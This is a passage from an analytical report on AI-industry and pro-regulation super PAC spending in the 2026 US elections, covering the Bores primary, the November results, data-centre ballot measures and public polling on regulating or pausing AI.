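Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium. According to Bullock, he then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state laws, and found one only after agreeing to substantial federal rules. Mythos is again part of the reason for the change, but the sponsors had begun making concessions in the Cruz-Blackburn deal and the White House framework before Mythos appeared.

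The 2025 fight also gave attorneys general, parents' groups, unions and conservative populists practice in working together. As Leicht observes, people with different aims can easily unite to stop a bill, but find it much harder to agree on one of their own. This also helps opponents of licensing, who have seldom had to pass anything apart from a few state right-to-compute laws. They usually need only a governor's veto or a Congress that fails to vote. They lost badly in 2025, when they needed a majority for a sweeping law of their own that threatened rules forty attorneys general wanted to keep.

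## What did the 2026 election spending achieve?

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, some of the AI industry's richest supporters launched Leading the Future to elect a Congress friendlier to the industry. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million super PAC network. A rival network, Public First, formed within months to help candidates who wanted more regulation. By November 2026, AI groups on both sides had spent about $79 million on congressional races, and most of the Republicans they backed in close contests had lost.

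### The two networks

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or slow the spread of AI's benefits. It wants one light national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, those three households supplied about 93 per cent of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised.

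The network spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. In October 2026 it added a third arm, Building the Future, for candidates who favour data centres. Its non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. That was much more than the total in its filings, probably because it included pledges and gifts to the non-profit.

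Public First has the same structure. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. A non-profit called Public First Action backs both.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both want Congress to pass a federal AI law, and neither lists a pause or a licence among its aims. Anthropic said when it announced its support for Public First Action that the group opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report. Public First might therefore accept a law that overrode the states if the federal rules were strong enough. The networks disagreed mainly about how strict those rules should be, so the results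 are weak evidence about whether voters want a pause.

### Anthropic's restricted gift

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept).

This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group with $20 million set aside for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so about $60 million came from other donors. By the end of September it had passed some $23 million to its two party arms, according to the filings in Transformer's campaign finance tracker (*Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*), which it could do without using Anthropic's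 gift.

A source told Axios at the end of June that Anthropic had made no further donation, but Sledge links to a Reuters report dated 22 July about a $20 million gift, which looks like a second one. Six Anthropic staff members, who faced no such restriction, had donated about $3.2 million to the network's super PACs by October, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

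### Other spenders

Several smaller groups also took part, including Innovation Council Action, which is aligned with the Trump administration. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers, both support AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran advertisements promoting AI.

Meta preferred to spend on state politics. It set up four committees, including one for Texas and one for Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Two others held a total of $65 million but were dormant in June, when Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that by August AI companies had put more than $20 million into state races, most of it from Meta and Google. State legislatures have passed far more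 AI laws than Congress has, so a company that worries about laws like California's has good reason to spend on state races.

### The primary in Manhattan

Almost a third of the AI money in congressional races went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District, which covers the middle of Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in it. The district is so safely Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

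Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. An early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, and Larsen's group added nearly $2 million. Outside groups, including some with no interest in AI, spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

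Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, even though AI groups had spent about twice as much for Bores as against him. This suggests that AI money did not decide the race, though Leading the Future could still say that it had helped to defeat the legislator who wrote a law it disliked.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future spent $8 million to replace one supporter of AI safety with another. It did not celebrate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who wants AI safety rules, won his primary in Utah.

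The attacks may even have helped Bores for a time. NPR's reporter thought they had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though as a losing candidate he had an obvious reason to say so. Still, few voters would otherwise have heard of a state law on AI incident reports.

Public First had spent about $26 million on federal races by 1 December, and well over half of that went to supporting Bores, who lost. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent about a fifth of its money opposing him.

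### How much did AI groups spend?

Published totals range from $29 million to $250 million because they count different things.

Sataua's figure of $79 million, which comes from White's tracker, is what AI super PACs on both sides spent independently to support or oppose candidates for 68 House and Senate seats. It excludes state races and the non-profits' general advertising about AI. Adding the state spending that Chenoweth reported in August brings the total to about $100 million, so the $110 million figure also in circulation probably includes state races. White's election-night page showed $112 million, but that figure combines AI and cryptocurrency money and covers only the general election (White, in *Election results*).

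The lowest figure, from *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), covers only groups that promote AI. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), but this is what donors gave to super PACs and non-profits, including unspent money. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

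The $79 million is the best measure of AI money in congressional elections. The $250 million figure includes cryptocurrency spending, so an opponent of the AI industry can quote it to make the industry's campaign look much larger. It also makes the industry's failure look larger, because the worst losses came from cryptocurrency spending.

### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. AI groups had mostly stayed out of the close races. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

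It spent heavily on only one competitive race. Two of its arms put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

The table shows the results of some closely watched races in which AI groups spent money, using figures from Sataua and White. Some of the money was for the primaries.

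| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
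| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

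Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the main challenger was an independent. The candidates' parties alone would have been enough to predict nearly all of these results, and knowing which AI network supported whom would have helped very little. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but two Republicans it supported also lost, and in Florida it lost directly to Leading the Future.

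AI money probably hurt Graham somewhat in South Carolina, though most of the swing against Graham would have happened anyway. The state looks like the best evidence of a backlash, because Andrews made an issue of the AI money. But Senator Roger Marshall also lost in Kansas, another strongly Republican state, with only $81,000 of AI support. Other big spenders also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"*, reported that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own campaigns.

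The national swing to the Democrats can't explain the result of one Los Angeles race, because both candidates were Democrats. Jimmy Gomez, a congressman friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive challenger. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article by two campaigners, calls the race an "AI proxy battle", but many other things could have decided a single race.

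### Why win rates do not measure influence

Before November, both networks had mostly backed winners. According to a CNBC report reposted in July by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

Groups can produce numbers like these by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing campaigns.

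Supporting a candidate who is sure to win may still give a donor influence, because the member of Congress may be grateful, or at least willing to take the donor's calls. That influence would appear later, in votes and in the wording of bills, so the number of victories does not measure it.

The results are even harder to interpret as evidence of voters' views on AI regulation because some advertisements focused on other issues. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to the Texas Tribune (2026). In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised in their advertisements to fight Trump and only occasionally referred to either industry (Fortune, 2026).

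Political advertising also persuades fewer voters than campaigners tend to assume. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in general elections persuade almost nobody on average. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. These findings give AI groups a good reason to concentrate on primaries, and suggest that Leading the Future would have changed few results by spending its unused millions in October.

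### Deterrence

A super PAC can also influence lawmakers it never runs ads against. Before the Manhattan vote, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would make little difference to AI law, and that the spending was mainly a message to other candidates. An assemblywoman in another state might read about the $8 million campaign against Bores and decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody would know she had considered it.

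The cryptocurrency industry's spending offers some evidence that lawmakers can be swayed by fear of election spending. Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and took credit when he lost. The following year Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry wanted on digital tokens tied to the dollar. Trump supported the law too, so fear of Fairshake was at most part of the reason it passed. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid.

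AI groups had less chance to frighten legislators. An ambitious legislator could see from the Manhattan race that a strict bill could attract $8 million in attacks, but also $17 million in support. A month after Bores lost, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits and incident reports. His defeat evidently did not deter those sponsors, though it may have discouraged others from proposing something stricter.

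### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 ballot measures on AI data centres, and Stan reports that they rejected the data centres in 40. The results did not follow the usual party lines, and they are the election's clearest evidence of attitudes to AI.

However, these measures are not a vote for slowing AI down. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Someone worried about electricity bills might not object if a company trained the same model in another state. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition.

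The votes could still slow frontier AI if enough places copied them, because developers need sites for their chips. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez can also cite them to support their data-centre moratorium. The timing was bad for Leading the Future, which had begun advertising for pro-data-centre candidates only weeks before the vote.

### What do Americans want?

Polls find much more support for regulating AI than for pausing it, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

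In September 2026 Politico published a survey of more than 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries. The polling company, Public First, is unrelated to the super PAC network of the same name. According to Ibrahim, 48 per cent of Americans agreed that "AI is now good enough" and supported pausing further advances to reduce the risks. The wording combines two separate ideas, since someone could want a pause for safety while thinking today's AI inadequate, or think it good enough without wanting the government to stop further development. It also mentions a benefit of pausing but no drawback.

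More Americans said their country should be willing to fall behind others in AI (43 per cent) than said it should not allow itself to (37 per cent). That is a surprisingly good result for supporters of a pause, given how heavily opponents rely on arguments about China. But the question did not mention China, and a campaign against a real pause would.

Majorities are larger on questions about rules. In a 2025 survey of about 3,100 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological strength, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Both surveys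 came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which are unlikely to have reduced people's concern.

Opponents of a pause can therefore still compete for public support, but those who oppose all new rules have mostly lost it. None of these surveys asked specifically about licensing, and "rules" might mean anything from requiring incident reports to giving a regulator the power to block releases.

We cannot infer how people vote from their concern about AI. The campaigners in *In These Times* cite a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 per cent of voters called data centres a key issue in choosing a candidate for Congress. But people readily agree that an issue is important when a pollster names it, and many may have chosen their party long before.

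### How opponents adapted

Leading the Future began to pull back before the election. It had $31.5 million in hand at the end of June, and in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Axios predicted that its heaviest spending was still to come. Instead, the super PAC finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. According to In These Times, it pulled back because it worried its support would hurt candidates. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

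Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reached a similar conclusion by October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. The remark was striking because OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors. It does not commit either man to stop giving, and $20 million would pay for many primary campaigns in 2028.

The Cato Institute sought a compromise. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published ten days after the election, Londoño (2026) warned that members wanted to pass heavy-handed rules but pointed out that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. He argued that this created an opening for light-touch regulation that addressed people's main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

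His reading of the votes is sound. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to reach the president. Although opponents of strict rules lost most of the contested races they spent money on, they can still block a federal licensing law until Trump leaves office in January 2029. But Democrats don't need to accept Londoño's bargain, because the California and New York laws stay in force if Congress does nothing.

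The new majority also has powers that don't require passing a bill, so the president can't veto their use. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and can subpoena company executives and documents. The campaigners who wrote for In These Times want Democrats to question AI chief executives about safety breaches, which would bring the events of summer 2026 back to public attention.
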